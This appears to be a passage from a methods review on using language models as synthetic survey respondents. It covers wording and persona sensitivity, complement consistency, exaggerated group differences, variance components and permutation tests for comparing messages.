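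They also compared asking questions one at a time with asking them all together. The models played 7,530 real survey respondents and rated their feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 to 100. With Llama 3.3 70B, asking everything at once brought the distributions for subgroups about 8% closer to the human ones, while the average error for individuals hardly changed. With the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, it made the distributions worse. Llama improved most on feelings towards gays and lesbians, where seeing the other questions moved its answers towards the middle of the scale, closer to the real ones. People also answer a question with the previous ones in mind, so the choice is not only a matter of format.

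Tosato and colleagues found that asking a model to reason before it answered their questionnaires often made its answers less consistent, because it produced different justifications each time and reached different conclusions. However, they ran the reasoning tests with a setting that makes the output more random, which may explain part of this effect. In Huang's tests, reasoning considerably reduced the largest yes/no biases but left some of the smaller ones in place.

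In Huang's most promising alternative, the model states its decision in its own words instead of choosing from fixed options, and a second model classifies the statement. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3% of these statements, and the resulting positions correlated strongly with the model's numerical ratings of the same dilemmas (median correlation 0.87). This would be harder for a survey with a five-point scale, because the classifier would have to distinguish "support" from "strongly support".

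In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) created 252 versions of one synthetic sample by combining different models, settings, personal details in the prompt and groupings of the questions. Versions that ranked people accurately often reproduced the spread of their answers poorly, or the other way round, so there was no single best format for researchers to adopt.

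### Complement consistency

The probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false should add up to one. This requirement, called complement consistency, is useful because it applies whatever the person's real opinion is.

The two claims have to cover every possibility without overlapping. In the example distribution, the Ohio woman has a 20% chance of supporting the $15 minimum wage, a 60% chance of opposing it and a 20% chance of being neutral. The probabilities of support and opposition don't have to add up to 100%, because she could be neutral. The complement of "she supports it" is "she does not support it", which includes being neutral and has a probability of 80%.

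Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.35 to "she supports it" and, in a separate prompt, 0.83 to "she does not support it". The two probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 1.18, so the answers are inconsistent by 0.18. The second answer implies that the probability of support is 0.17 rather than 0.35.

*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) runs this test on simulated agents that influence one another. Each agent sees a claim, its own previous estimate of the claim's probability and its neighbours' estimates, and then gives a new estimate. In one example, the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 that a hidden token is red, and two of its four neighbours estimate 0.8. The reversed version gives the same information, but the claim is that the token is blue, so the agent starts at 0.75 and the same two neighbours estimate 0.2.

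Imel and Qi tested three small open models. One of them, Qwen3-4B, gave paired answers that added up to 1.18 on average across 2,304 agent states from a running simulation. When the prompt also included the original source of the information, the sum fell to about 0.89, so the error changed direction. On 48 real fact-checking claims, Qwen's sums averaged 1.35 for true claims and 1.02 for false ones. The average for false claims is close to 1 because large errors in both directions cancelled out. The typical pair still missed 1 by 0.29.

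In artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes, all three models showed inconsistencies two to ten times as large as the effect of a paraphrase. A simulation can therefore pass a paraphrase test and still depend on whether the question is about red or blue. Asking each question 80 times and averaging the answers did not remove the inconsistencies, because they were mostly a steady bias rather than random variation between runs.

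The inconsistency also carried over into later rounds. Imel and Qi set up pairs of populations that started as exact mirror images and received the same evidence. With all three models, the pairs were no longer mirror images after five rounds. The gap kept growing for Llama and Gemma when the evidence was visible, but stayed roughly level for Qwen.

Their repair is to ask both versions and average them:

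repaired probability = (answer to the claim + 1 − answer to its complement) / 2

For the Ohio woman this gives (0.35 + 0.17) / 2, or 0.26, and the complement gets 0.74. If she turns out not to support the increase, the squared errors of the two original answers are 0.35² and 0.17², which average 0.076. The repaired answer has a squared error of 0.26², or 0.068. Averaging the answers always gives a lower squared error than the mean of the two original squared errors, unless the answers already agreed. In this case, though, the second wording alone would have been better, with a squared error of 0.029.

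The same thing happened in the simulations. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) after five rounds in which the agents could see the evidence.

| Model | Original wording | Complementary wording | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.071 | 0.345 | 0.153 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.261 | 0.291 | 0.116 |

The repaired version beat both wordings only for Gemma. It is still a sensible choice for a researcher who can't tell in advance which wording will work better, though it requires asking every question twice. The repair makes the answers consistent, but they can still be inaccurate.

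### Small changes that should matter

Models can also fail by giving the same answer when rewording changes a question's meaning, as Schröder and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They started with 30 short moral scenarios on which models were already known to match human ratings well, and confirmed the match. Then they changed a few words in each scenario so that it looked much the same but meant something different.

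The models' ratings of the original and altered scenarios were nearly identical, according to Cummins's summary. People's ratings differed. For example, people rated a campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners as much less moral than one to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, whereas the models rated the two about equally. People also thought it wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, which had the same problem despite being trained specifically on data from psychology experiments. Current models are much stronger and may well do better, but closely matching people's answers to familiar questions is not enough to show that they do.

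These models would have done very well on a paraphrase test, because their answers hardly changed when the wording did. To catch this, a tester needs to include changes that look equally small but alter the meaning. For the Ohio woman, one rewording could replace "raising" with "increasing", and another could replace "$15" with "$50". Suppose one simulation moves by 0.05 points after the first change and 0.10 after the second, while another moves by 0.20 and 1.40. The first simulation is four times as stable under the harmless rewording, but the second is better because its answer shifts roughly as a real person's would when the proposed minimum wage is $50.

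## Rewording the persona

A tester can change the persona prompt in three ways without changing the question. The table applies each change to the example of the Ohio woman and the $15 minimum wage.

| Change | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, other words | A list of attributes becomes a sentence | The answer stays |
| Irrelevant fact added | "She was born on a Tuesday" | The answer stays |
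| Relevant attribute swapped | "Leans Republican" becomes "leans Democratic" | The answer shifts by as much as real people with these attributes differ |

Rewording a question can change real people's answers, so a tester needs human data to know how much change to expect. Restating the persona requires no such data. A real woman in Ohio never reads the persona that describes her, so her opinion can't depend on whether it is written as a list or a sentence. If the simulated answer changes by more than run-to-run noise, the change is an error in the simulation.

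Judging a swap does require human data, and it is easy to use the wrong group for comparison. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans nationally support the increase, but the figures are 60% and 35% among women in their fifties in Ohio who finished high school. Changing the Ohio persona from Republican to Democrat should then raise support by 25 points, not the national 40, because the rest of the description stays the same. Party is a popular choice for such swaps, including in tests of simulated deliberation.

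It is often hard to tell which kind of change a tester has made. Many researchers signal ethnicity with a surname, so that "a Hispanic woman" becomes "Ms. Garcia". The surname is weaker evidence of ethnicity than the description, since some women called Garcia are not Hispanic. It may also suggest other things, such as where her family came from. Added facts raise the same difficulty. Owning a pickup truck has no logical connection to the minimum wage, but truck owners may well vote differently from other people, so a slight shift in the model's answer could be correct. A day of birth is a safer fact to add.

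### The same facts in other words

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 studies that used personas and found that these described people in very different ways. Most told the model to be the person ("You are a Hispanic woman"), others told it to think of such a person, and a few wrote an interview in which the person states her gender and race before the survey question. To indicate the person's demographic group, most studies used plain words, some used labelled facts ("a person of race 'Hispanic' and gender 'female'"), and a few used names.

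Lutz and colleagues combined the three role formats with the three kinds of cue, and phrased each of the nine combinations in two ways, such as "You are" and "Act as". Five open models then answered 100 Pew Research Center questions as members of eight groups, such as Black men and Asian women. The versions with names used ten surnames for each group. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and the real group's answers, averaged over the questions. Lower scores are better, and random answers scored 0.25. The table shows the results for OLMo-2-7B, the small model that came closest to the human answers.

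| Role format | Title and surname | Plain words | Labelled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are ..." | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "Think of ..." | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Interview | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In a regression that separated the effects of each choice, the interview format slightly reduced the distance from the human answers in four of the five models, by 0.006 to 0.019 compared with "You are". It made no significant difference in the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B. Surnames reduced the distance by 0.010 in OLMo-2-32B, increased it by 0.005 in Llama 3.1 8B, and had no significant effect in the other three. Switching between the two phrasings of a template changed the distance significantly only in the two OLMo models, by at most 0.006.

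The choice of group mattered more than the wording of the persona. Simulated answers were 0.030 to 0.041 closer to the real ones for Black personas than for White ones. In the four models that the interview format helped, this difference was two to seven times as large as the benefit of the format.

These results measure accuracy, but two prompts can be equally far from the human answers and still produce different answers. Chen and colleagues counted the answers that changed when they rewrote the same demographic facts from a bulleted profile into a sentence ("a person with ..."). About 9% of answers on the General Social Survey flipped for both Claude models. That is several times the run-to-run noise, and almost as many as flipped when they reversed the answer options.

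The choice of cue can have far larger effects when the model writes freely. Lutz and colleagues also asked the personas to describe themselves, always in English. When the prompt told OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic man, woman or nonbinary person, 99% of the self-descriptions came back in another language, but none did when the prompt used surnames such as Garcia and Lopez instead. Surnames caused other problems, though. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name meant to signal a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Several other surnames used for Black Americans, such as Diallo and Mensah, are West African, so they may suggest a recent immigrant more than a typical Black American.

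Most surprisingly, OLMo-2-7B, with an average distance of 0.13, beat much larger models. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did no better than random answers, and often worse. The reason seems to be overconfidence. In 88% of cases, Llama put more than 0.999 of its probability on a single option. Suppose 60% of a group choose one of two options and 40% choose the other. A model that puts all its probability on the majority answer is 0.40 away from the group, while a model that splits its probability evenly is only 0.10 away, even though it doesn't identify the majority answer. Llama was good at identifying the most common answer, so the result is weak evidence that small models represent groups' opinions better. It is stronger evidence against using a large model's token probabilities to estimate how a group's opinions are distributed.

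### Added facts

Some tasks can test whether irrelevant facts about a persona affect a model's answers, because social identity should make no difference to them. A Hispanic persona, for example, should be neither better nor worse at algebra than any other. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) gave five small open models about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with right answers, in subjects from algebra to medicine. The models played 41 personas, including occupations ("a biologist") and social groups ("a Hispanic person").

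Each persona answered under 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona, four wordings of the task and three temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Guerra-Solano and Li calculated three kinds of instability:

- Accuracy: the average difference in a persona's score between two settings.
- Outcome: how much a persona's rank among the 41 varies, with more weight on settings where the personas' scores differ more.
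- Question: of all the questions a persona got right in at least one setting, the share it did not get right in every setting.

Question instability can be high even when the score doesn't change. Suppose a persona answers questions 1 to 4 correctly in one setting and questions 3 to 6 in another. Its score is the same both times, but it answered only two of the six questions correctly in both settings, so its question instability is 67%. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between settings, but its question instability was 58%.

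That figure is less alarming than it looks, because one miss in 48 settings is enough to count a question as unstable. Even if a persona got each question right 99% of the time, independently across settings, 38% of questions would count as unstable. Still, answers can evidently change a lot while the average stays nearly constant, and a synthetic sample could have the same problem.

The wording of the task caused more instability than the wording of the persona or the temperature. The bare description ("a biologist") was generally the most stable persona wording, and longer instructions to adopt an identity were less stable. Guerra-Solano and Li found that the best and worst personas differed between a stable setting and an unstable one. Opinion questions have no right answers, so these numbers don't apply to them, but a tester can adapt the measures by replacing accuracy with average support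 for a policy and checking whether the same group remains the most supportive when the prompt changes.

Guerra-Solano and Li also argue that stability should mean different things for different personas. A simulated biologist should reliably know biology, but a simulated social group should give varied answers because its members differ from one another. The amount of variation should stay the same across prompts. Likewise, the Ohio persona's distribution of answers should stay the same after a rewording, even if individual answers differ.

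Many simulations add much more than one stray fact to a persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with personas that contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. Language models then added measurable facts such as income and occupation, then subjective ones such as party and hobbies, and finally free-form descriptions. Llama 3.1 70B used the personas to simulate the 2024 US presidential election. The census-only personas came closest to the real result. The simulated vote moved further towards the Democrats as the personas gained more generated detail, until the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, even though the models had probably seen those results in training. Several prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

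Most of this detail is relevant. A party affiliation strongly predicts a vote, but here a language model had invented it. Such inventions distort P(persona) in the formula for population estimates, so the estimate can be wrong even if the model predicts every persona's answer correctly. To test the effect of an irrelevant fact, a tester should therefore add the same fact to every persona rather than let a model choose the details.

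### Relevant attributes

If a model uses relevant facts as it should, describing the respondent should make its predictions more accurate. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They used more than 70,000 pairs, each matching a US respondent with one of 31 questions from the World Values Survey. The persona prompt listed up to eight of the respondent's attributes, including age, education, income, religion and ethnicity. A control prompt asked the same questions without describing anyone.

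The persona descriptions barely helped. Llama-2-13B matched the respondent's answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 39.1% and 39.8%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few. For example, both models predicted confidence in the United Nations more accurately with a persona.

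Accuracy also changed within subgroups even though the totals were stable, and the largest changes tended to be in the smallest groups. With a persona, Qwen's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 37.1% for 15 Orthodox Christians and fell from 40.9% to 38.3% for 27 Buddhists, but these figures are unreliable because the samples are so small. Taday Morocho and colleagues reasonably treat the redistribution of errors as a risk, but it did not always make the simulation less equal. Llama became more accurate for 506 people on low incomes (34.7% to 36.6%) and less accurate for 1,595 on medium incomes (37.9% to 36.7%), which nearly closed the gap between them. Both models are small, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the researchers ran each prompt only once, without rewording it.

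Newer and larger models also do little to improve predictions of individuals' answers. Chen and colleagues compared four models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the General Social Survey, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only equalled it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time and the models 17% to 28%.

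Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly an attribute predicts answers, using eta squared, the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support the minimum-wage increase, and the two groups are the same size. Overall support is 50%, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Each group is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.1², or 0.01. Eta squared is 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%. Party explains little of the variation despite the 20-point gap, because people within each party disagree so much.

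If 95% of simulated Democrats and 5% of simulated Republicans supported the increase, eta squared would be 0.45² / 0.25, or 81%. Several of the models' answers looked like this. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among real Americans and 60% to 69% in the simulations. These are extreme cases, and the typical excess on the General Social Survey was 3 to 10 percentage points. But the error was nearly always in the same direction, and the larger models were no better than the smaller ones.

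Asking a model for a single answer makes some of the exaggeration almost automatic. Even if its estimates of 60% support among Democrats and 40% among Republicans were exactly right, always giving each persona's more likely answer would put every Democrat in favour and every Republican against. Party would then explain 100% of the variation. Written probabilities should avoid this, but Sonnet's typical excess was about 10 points with them and 8 with single answers, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

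This matters to anyone who uses a synthetic sample to compare groups. Sonnet's single answers typically made the gap between the highest and lowest group 2.3 times too large on the General Social Survey and 2.5 times too large on the World Values Survey. It also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% and 72% of comparisons, respectively. On one World Values Survey question about who should provide for people, education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points in reality but by 74 points in the simulation. Swapping the party in the Ohio persona could therefore move the answer in the right direction but by far too much.

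### Checks that need little human data

Measuring a gap normally requires a survey. Neumann and colleagues propose three cheaper checks that a team can run before paying for one. The team can use these checks to reject a simulation, but not to show that it is accurate.

**The average should lie between the groups.** If simulated men and women rate how harmful a claim is, an average person's rating should fall somewhere between theirs. Neumann and colleagues express its position as a weight:

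q = (average persona − women) / (men − women)

Suppose men rate a claim 2.8, women rate it 3.6 and the average persona rates it 3.3. Then q is (3.3 − 3.6) / (2.8 − 3.6), or 0.375. A population with 37.5% men and 62.5% women would average 3.3, so the three ratings are compatible. If the average persona rates the claim 4.1 instead, q is −0.625. No mixture of the simulated men and women averages 4.1, so at least one of the three ratings must be wrong, though the check can't show which.

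Neumann and colleagues calculate q for every claim on a topic and use random resampling to test whether any single weight between 0 and 1 could fit the results. They tried four models, four wordings of the average persona and four divisive topics. Only 13 of the 64 combinations passed. Mistral Large failed every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo passed with all four wordings on abortion and none of them on the other topics.

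This result should be read with care because a model may interpret "neutral" as impartial rather than average, which is why Neumann and colleagues tried several wordings. The weight q is also very sensitive to small differences when the groups' ratings are close. If men score 3.00, women 3.02 and the average persona 3.05, q is −1.5, although the average persona is only 0.03 points above the women. The resampling allows for some of this, but q itself is a poor guide to how serious a failure is. A pass can also mean little, because a model that gives every persona the same rating will always pass.

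**Answers should stay stable across minor updates.** The abortion ratings described earlier were not the only ones to shift. Between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans changed by 2.05 points, and women's by 0.50. On illegal immigration, men's ratings rose by 0.39 while women's fell by 1.05. The prompts were identical, and real opinion would hardly have changed this much in seven months. A team can guard against such shifts by using a fixed version of a model for as long as the provider offers it, and by repeating the tests before moving to a new one.

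Gaps between personas should appear only where there is reason to expect them. GPT-3.5 failed this check by showing a gender gap on trivial claims, and GPT-4 failed it by showing none on abortion. Neumann and colleagues then collected ratings from real people on ten topics and found that this simple check had been informative. The models with a gap on trivial claims also tended to exaggerate gender differences on other topics. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 overstated them by 0.84 points on entertainment and 1.05 on health and science. The models with no clear gap on abortion also understated real differences elsewhere, by 0.65 to 1.15 points on claims about Black Americans. The pattern is encouraging, but seven model versions are too few to establish a firm rule.

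Newer models understated the differences between men and women here, whereas Chen and colleagues found exaggerated differences, most strongly between political groups. Neumann and colleagues suggest that some models may be avoiding showing disagreement between the sexes, and such a model could still exaggerate political differences. A tester should therefore check each attribute that the study will compare, because the direction of the error in one attribute doesn't reliably predict the direction in another.

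The version that Neumann and colleagues published in March 2026 keeps the checks on averages and expected gaps. It covers nine models and also tests fine-tuning (further training on relevant data) and in-context learning (adding examples to the prompt). No combination passed both checks.

### Personas built from earlier answers

Persona prompts can also include a respondent's own answers to other questions, and there is some evidence that these simulations are more stable. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) used two surveys of attitudes to automated cars and light electric vehicles. They gave the models some of each person's answers and had them predict the rest. For 100 respondents with half of their answers known, they worded the instruction in four equivalent ways. In one version they asked for answers based on what the model could infer from the previous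 ones, and in another they asked for a coherent personality and set of values.

The table shows agreement with the respondents' real answers, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large misses more than small ones. The last column shows agreement when the model was instructed to contradict the earlier answers.

| Model | Four equivalent instructions | Instruction to contradict |
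|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.568 to 0.585 | −0.418 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.605 to 0.621 | −0.449 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.532 to 0.564 | −0.327 |

The differences among equivalent instructions are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty of each figure, roughly ±0.06 to ±0.09. The last column also shows that the models did not ignore the instruction.

However, these results are not directly comparable with those of the other studies. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl reworded the instruction and left the facts about the person unchanged, whereas Chen and colleagues rewrote the facts. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl also report overall agreement, not the number of answers that changed. If a new instruction corrects 10 answers and makes 10 similar ones wrong, kappa stays about the same even though 20 answers have changed.

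The surveys may also have made it easy for the models to give stable opinions. A model told that someone intends to buy an automated car can guess that the same person would trust one. To measure this overlap, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl built a simple baseline that picks the answer closest in meaning to one the person has already given. Given half of the answers, it reached a kappa of about 0.4 in both surveys. Given only a fifth, the language models did no better than the baseline on light electric vehicles. Earlier answers probably do constrain a simulated opinion more than demographics do, at least when they concern the same subject. The Ohio woman's views on taxes and unions should help more than her age, but it is less clear that her views on automated cars would.

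## Separating a real effect from wording noise

Suppose a campaign wants to know which of two messages about the $15 minimum wage would win more support. It shows both to a synthetic sample, and support is three percentage points higher after the first. Simulated answers also change with the wording of the question and the persona, so the difference could come from the messages or from an arbitrary choice of phrasing. Simulating more people doesn't solve this problem.

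### Four sources of variation

The figures in the table are invented. Each is the average answer to the minimum-wage question over many runs, on the five-point scale. The three wordings of the question mean the same thing.

| Persona | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio woman | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Chicago renter | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Iowa farmer | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
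| Average | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The Ohio woman's average is 0.7 below the overall average of 3.2, which is her persona effect. Wording 1 lowers the average by 0.2, which is its wording effect. With only these two effects, her average under wording 1 would be 3.2 − 0.7 − 0.2, or 2.3. It is actually 2.2. The remaining difference of 0.1 is a persona-by-wording effect, meaning that this wording lowers her answer slightly more than other people's. Any single answer also differs from 2.2 because of run-to-run noise.

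Each of these effects has a variance (V), and each variance shrinks at its own rate. With N personas, M wordings and R runs of each prompt, the average answer has the variance

V(persona) / N + V(wording) / M + V(persona × wording) / (N × M) + V(run) / (N × M × R)

The formula comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychological testing. Messing (2026) applies a longer version to language models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The second term is important here because it contains no N, so adding personas doesn't change it.

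Suppose the four variances are 0.60, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.20. The next table compares the true standard error (the typical distance from the average over all suitable wordings) with the one a researcher would calculate from the spread across personas.

| Personas | Wordings | Runs | True standard error | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
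| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Using ten times as many wordings halves the true error, while using ten times as many personas takes the same number of model calls and barely reduces it. The extra personas also make the result look far more certain than it is. With one wording, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the right value about 60% of the time with 100 personas, but only 23% of the time with 1,000. Messing found a milder version of this problem in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better. Intervals based on one prompt and one judging model were reasonable for 100 comparisons, but contained the right value only 78% of the time for 2,000.

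Psychologists have the same problem when they show many participants the same few photographs. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes the substantial biases that arise when an analysis ignores that the photographs are also a sample.

*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of group size and wording. Groups of simulated people took part in 30 experiments based on classic human studies. The score is the share of runs in which the effect had the same direction as in the human study, minus the share in which it had the opposite direction. The model GLM-5.3 scored 0.45. It scored 0.43 with 1.5 times as many simulated people and 0.52 with twice as many, and neither change was significant. Across five paraphrases of the role instruction, the score ranged from 0.22 to 0.59. This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of wording,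 because the gap between the best and worst of five paraphrases overstates what a typical paraphrase does. The simulated people also interacted, so changing the group size slightly changed the experiment itself.

Many studies use only one wording, so it is hard to estimate how large the wording component usually is. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents from participants in the European Social Survey. The persona accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 19% in the real people's. Run-to-run variation was 12% as large as the variation that the persona left unexplained among real people. But the study used a single wording, so a wording effect would have moved all the answers together and would not appear in these shares.

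Repeating the same prompt can't reveal a wording effect. In a test of GPT-5.1's own values, *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) reports that three runs were enough for fairly stable estimates, but the model's value profiles correlated at only 0.10 to 0.30 across paraphrases. Drawing only one answer per wording can exaggerate the influence of prompts, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), because run-to-run noise can be mistaken for a wording effect.

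Real people also react to a question's wording, so a pollster who wants to predict answers to one exact question should keep that wording fixed and average only over different persona descriptions and surrounding instructions.

### When two identical products seem to differ

Most simulations make comparisons, and wording noise can affect those too. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studied this with 100 simulated shoppers, each given an age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. Each persona read a customer's statement, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answered yes or no when asked if it would be interested in the product. The study used 50 paraphrases of the statement about sneakers and 25 of the one about boots. Ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families answered every prompt 20 times.

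Helm and Priebe tested how often the usual tests give false alarms by splitting the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and comparing the halves. A valid test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of such comparisons. They tried the sign test, which counts how many personas prefer each message, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the strength of the preferences. In the worst settings, both found a significant difference more than 80% of the time.

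Both tests treat each persona as independent evidence. But every persona gets the same paraphrases, so if "athletic casual shoes" sounds less appealing than "sneakers", that wording lowers interest across all of them. Adding personas then makes false alarms more common. With five wordings and five runs, the sign test's false-alarm rate for Qwen3 8B rose from 28% with 10 personas to 71% with 50.

Some of the paraphrases were not quite equivalent ("running shoes" is narrower than "sneakers"), which probably added to the problem. Stricter paraphrases might have produced fewer false alarms, but they would not have made the personas independent.

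Helm and Priebe describe the process with a model of the log-odds of a yes, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. For persona i and wording j:

log-odds for message A = baseline(i) + u(j) + e(i, j)

log-odds for message B = baseline(i) + b + u(j) + e(i, j)

Here b is the real difference between the messages, u(j) is a wording effect that all personas share, and e(i, j) is one persona's own reaction to the wording. ρ (rho) is the fraction of the wording variance that all personas share. When ρ is 0, each persona reacts in its own way and the reactions average out as personas are added, whereas when ρ is 1, all personas shift together. Estimates of ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 in nine of the ten models, and the tenth model always answered yes. For Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, a typical shared shift would raise a persona's chance of saying yes from 50% to about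 74%.

### A test that counts wordings

Helm and Priebe's solution is to treat the wordings, rather than the personas, as the separate pieces of evidence. Their permutation test works as follows:

1. For each wording, average the answers over all personas and runs, and subtract the average for message B from the average for message A.
2. Average these differences over the wordings.
3. Flip the signs of the differences in every possible combination, and calculate the average again each time. If the messages are equally effective, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign.
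4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With many wordings, a random sample of combinations is enough.

Suppose the campaign tests its two messages on 50 personas with six wordings. The table shows the percentage who support the $15 minimum wage.

| Wording | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After message A | 46 | 51 | 44 | 40 | 47 | 43 |
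| After message B | 40 | 47 | 39 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| Difference | +6 | +4 | +5 | −1 | +3 | +1 |

The differences add up to 18, so the average is 3 points. Six differences have 2⁶, or 64, possible combinations of signs. If all were positive, they would add up to 20. Making either of the two 1-point differences negative gives 18, and any other change gives less. Three combinations therefore reach at least 18, and reversing all their signs gives three more that reach −18 or lower. The p-value is 6/64, or 0.094, so the result is not significant at the 5% level.

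Suppose that 35 of the 50 personas preferred message A on average. A sign test would give a p-value of about 0.007, and the campaign would confidently choose message A. The permutation test would give a higher p-value because the evidence comes from six wordings, one of which favored the other message. In the sneaker comparisons, the permutation test's false-alarm rate was between 0% and 8% for every model and setting that Helm and Priebe list.

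### Why five wordings are too few

With five wordings, there are only 32 combinations of signs. Even if all five differences favour message A, the opposite combination is equally extreme, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, and the test can never reject at the 5% level. Rejecting at that level takes at least six wordings. With six, the smallest p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, and the test rejects only if all six differences have the same sign.

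This contradicts one of the paper's theorems, which states that for any fixed number of wordings, the test becomes certain to detect any real effect as the number of personas grows. With one wording, the p-value is always 1, so the test can never detect an effect. The proof assumes that the cutoff for the most extreme 5% of sign combinations is below the largest possible average, but with five wordings, 6.25% of the combinations give that largest average. At the 5% level, the theorem holds only with at least six wordings.

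The paper's comparison of designs has the same flaw. Helm and Priebe report that 20 wordings with 5 runs each detect the difference between sneakers and boots far more often than 5 wordings with 20 runs each. Some of that advantage is automatic, because the exact test can't detect any difference with only five wordings. Yet they report detection rates of up to 67% with five wordings. Sampling the sign combinations at random can produce a p-value below 0.05 by luck, but with 1,000 random combinations this would happen only about one time in 18, even when all five differences have the same sign. Perhaps the software shuffled all ten wordings between the two messages. That would allow 252 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.008, but it isn't the test the paper describes.

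Another problem with the notation is that both equations contain the same u(j) and e(i, j). When b is zero, a persona therefore has exactly the same probability of saying yes to either message. The wording effects cancel, the remaining noise is independent across personas, and the sign test would be valid. In the sneaker data, however, the two halves contain different paraphrases. The third sentence in one half is unrelated to the third in the other, so each message needs its own wording effect, u(A, j) and u(B, j). Only the difference between these two effects causes false alarms.

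With this correction, the argument against the standard tests still holds, and the permutation test remains valid as long as neither message gets systematically better phrasing. But the theorem about adding personas fails, even with six or more wordings, because adding personas does not shrink the difference between the wording effects. The chance of detecting a real effect therefore levels off below 100%.

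A better design would have the campaign put both messages into the same six templates and change nothing else. A template that raises support by 5 points after either message then has no effect on the comparison. A template that raises support by 5 points after message A but only 2 after message B still adds 3 points to the difference, but averaging over several templates reduces this kind of error.

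### Many defensible set-ups

Wording is only one of the choices a researcher makes. Cummins counted how many different conclusions a few reasonable choices could produce. The 252 synthetic samples mentioned earlier all simulated the same 85 people, who had completed one scale on belief in a just world and another on racial preference.

The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real people. Among the simulated people, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate version, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. At a temperature of 1.5 the correlation fell to −0.18, and at 0.5 it fell to zero.

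A correlation based on 85 people is imprecise, so some of this range is due to chance, but chance alone would give a standard deviation of only about 0.10. The 31 usable versions run at temperature zero, where run-to-run noise should be small, had a standard deviation of 0.37, so the choices evidently mattered much more than the noise.

Cummins then re-examined a study by Argyle and colleagues that had tested whether simulated answers reproduce the relationships among survey variables such as party, church attendance and vote. In the original study, the strengths of the simulated and human relationships correlated at 0.72. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents, and 53 of the configurations produced enough usable answers. Their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58, so a researcher who tried only one configuration could have judged the method a success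 or a failure depending on which one they chose.

Success in one study also did not carry over to the other. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full personal details and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study, but in the first it ranked near the 27th percentile for recovering the correlation between the two scales. Choosing the best configuration on part of the data did not reliably help either. In the first study, Cummins found a configuration that missed the human correlation by 0.003 in one half of the participants but by 0.38 in the other half. The same procedure worked well in the second study, which had many more participants.

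### Fixing the prompts in advance

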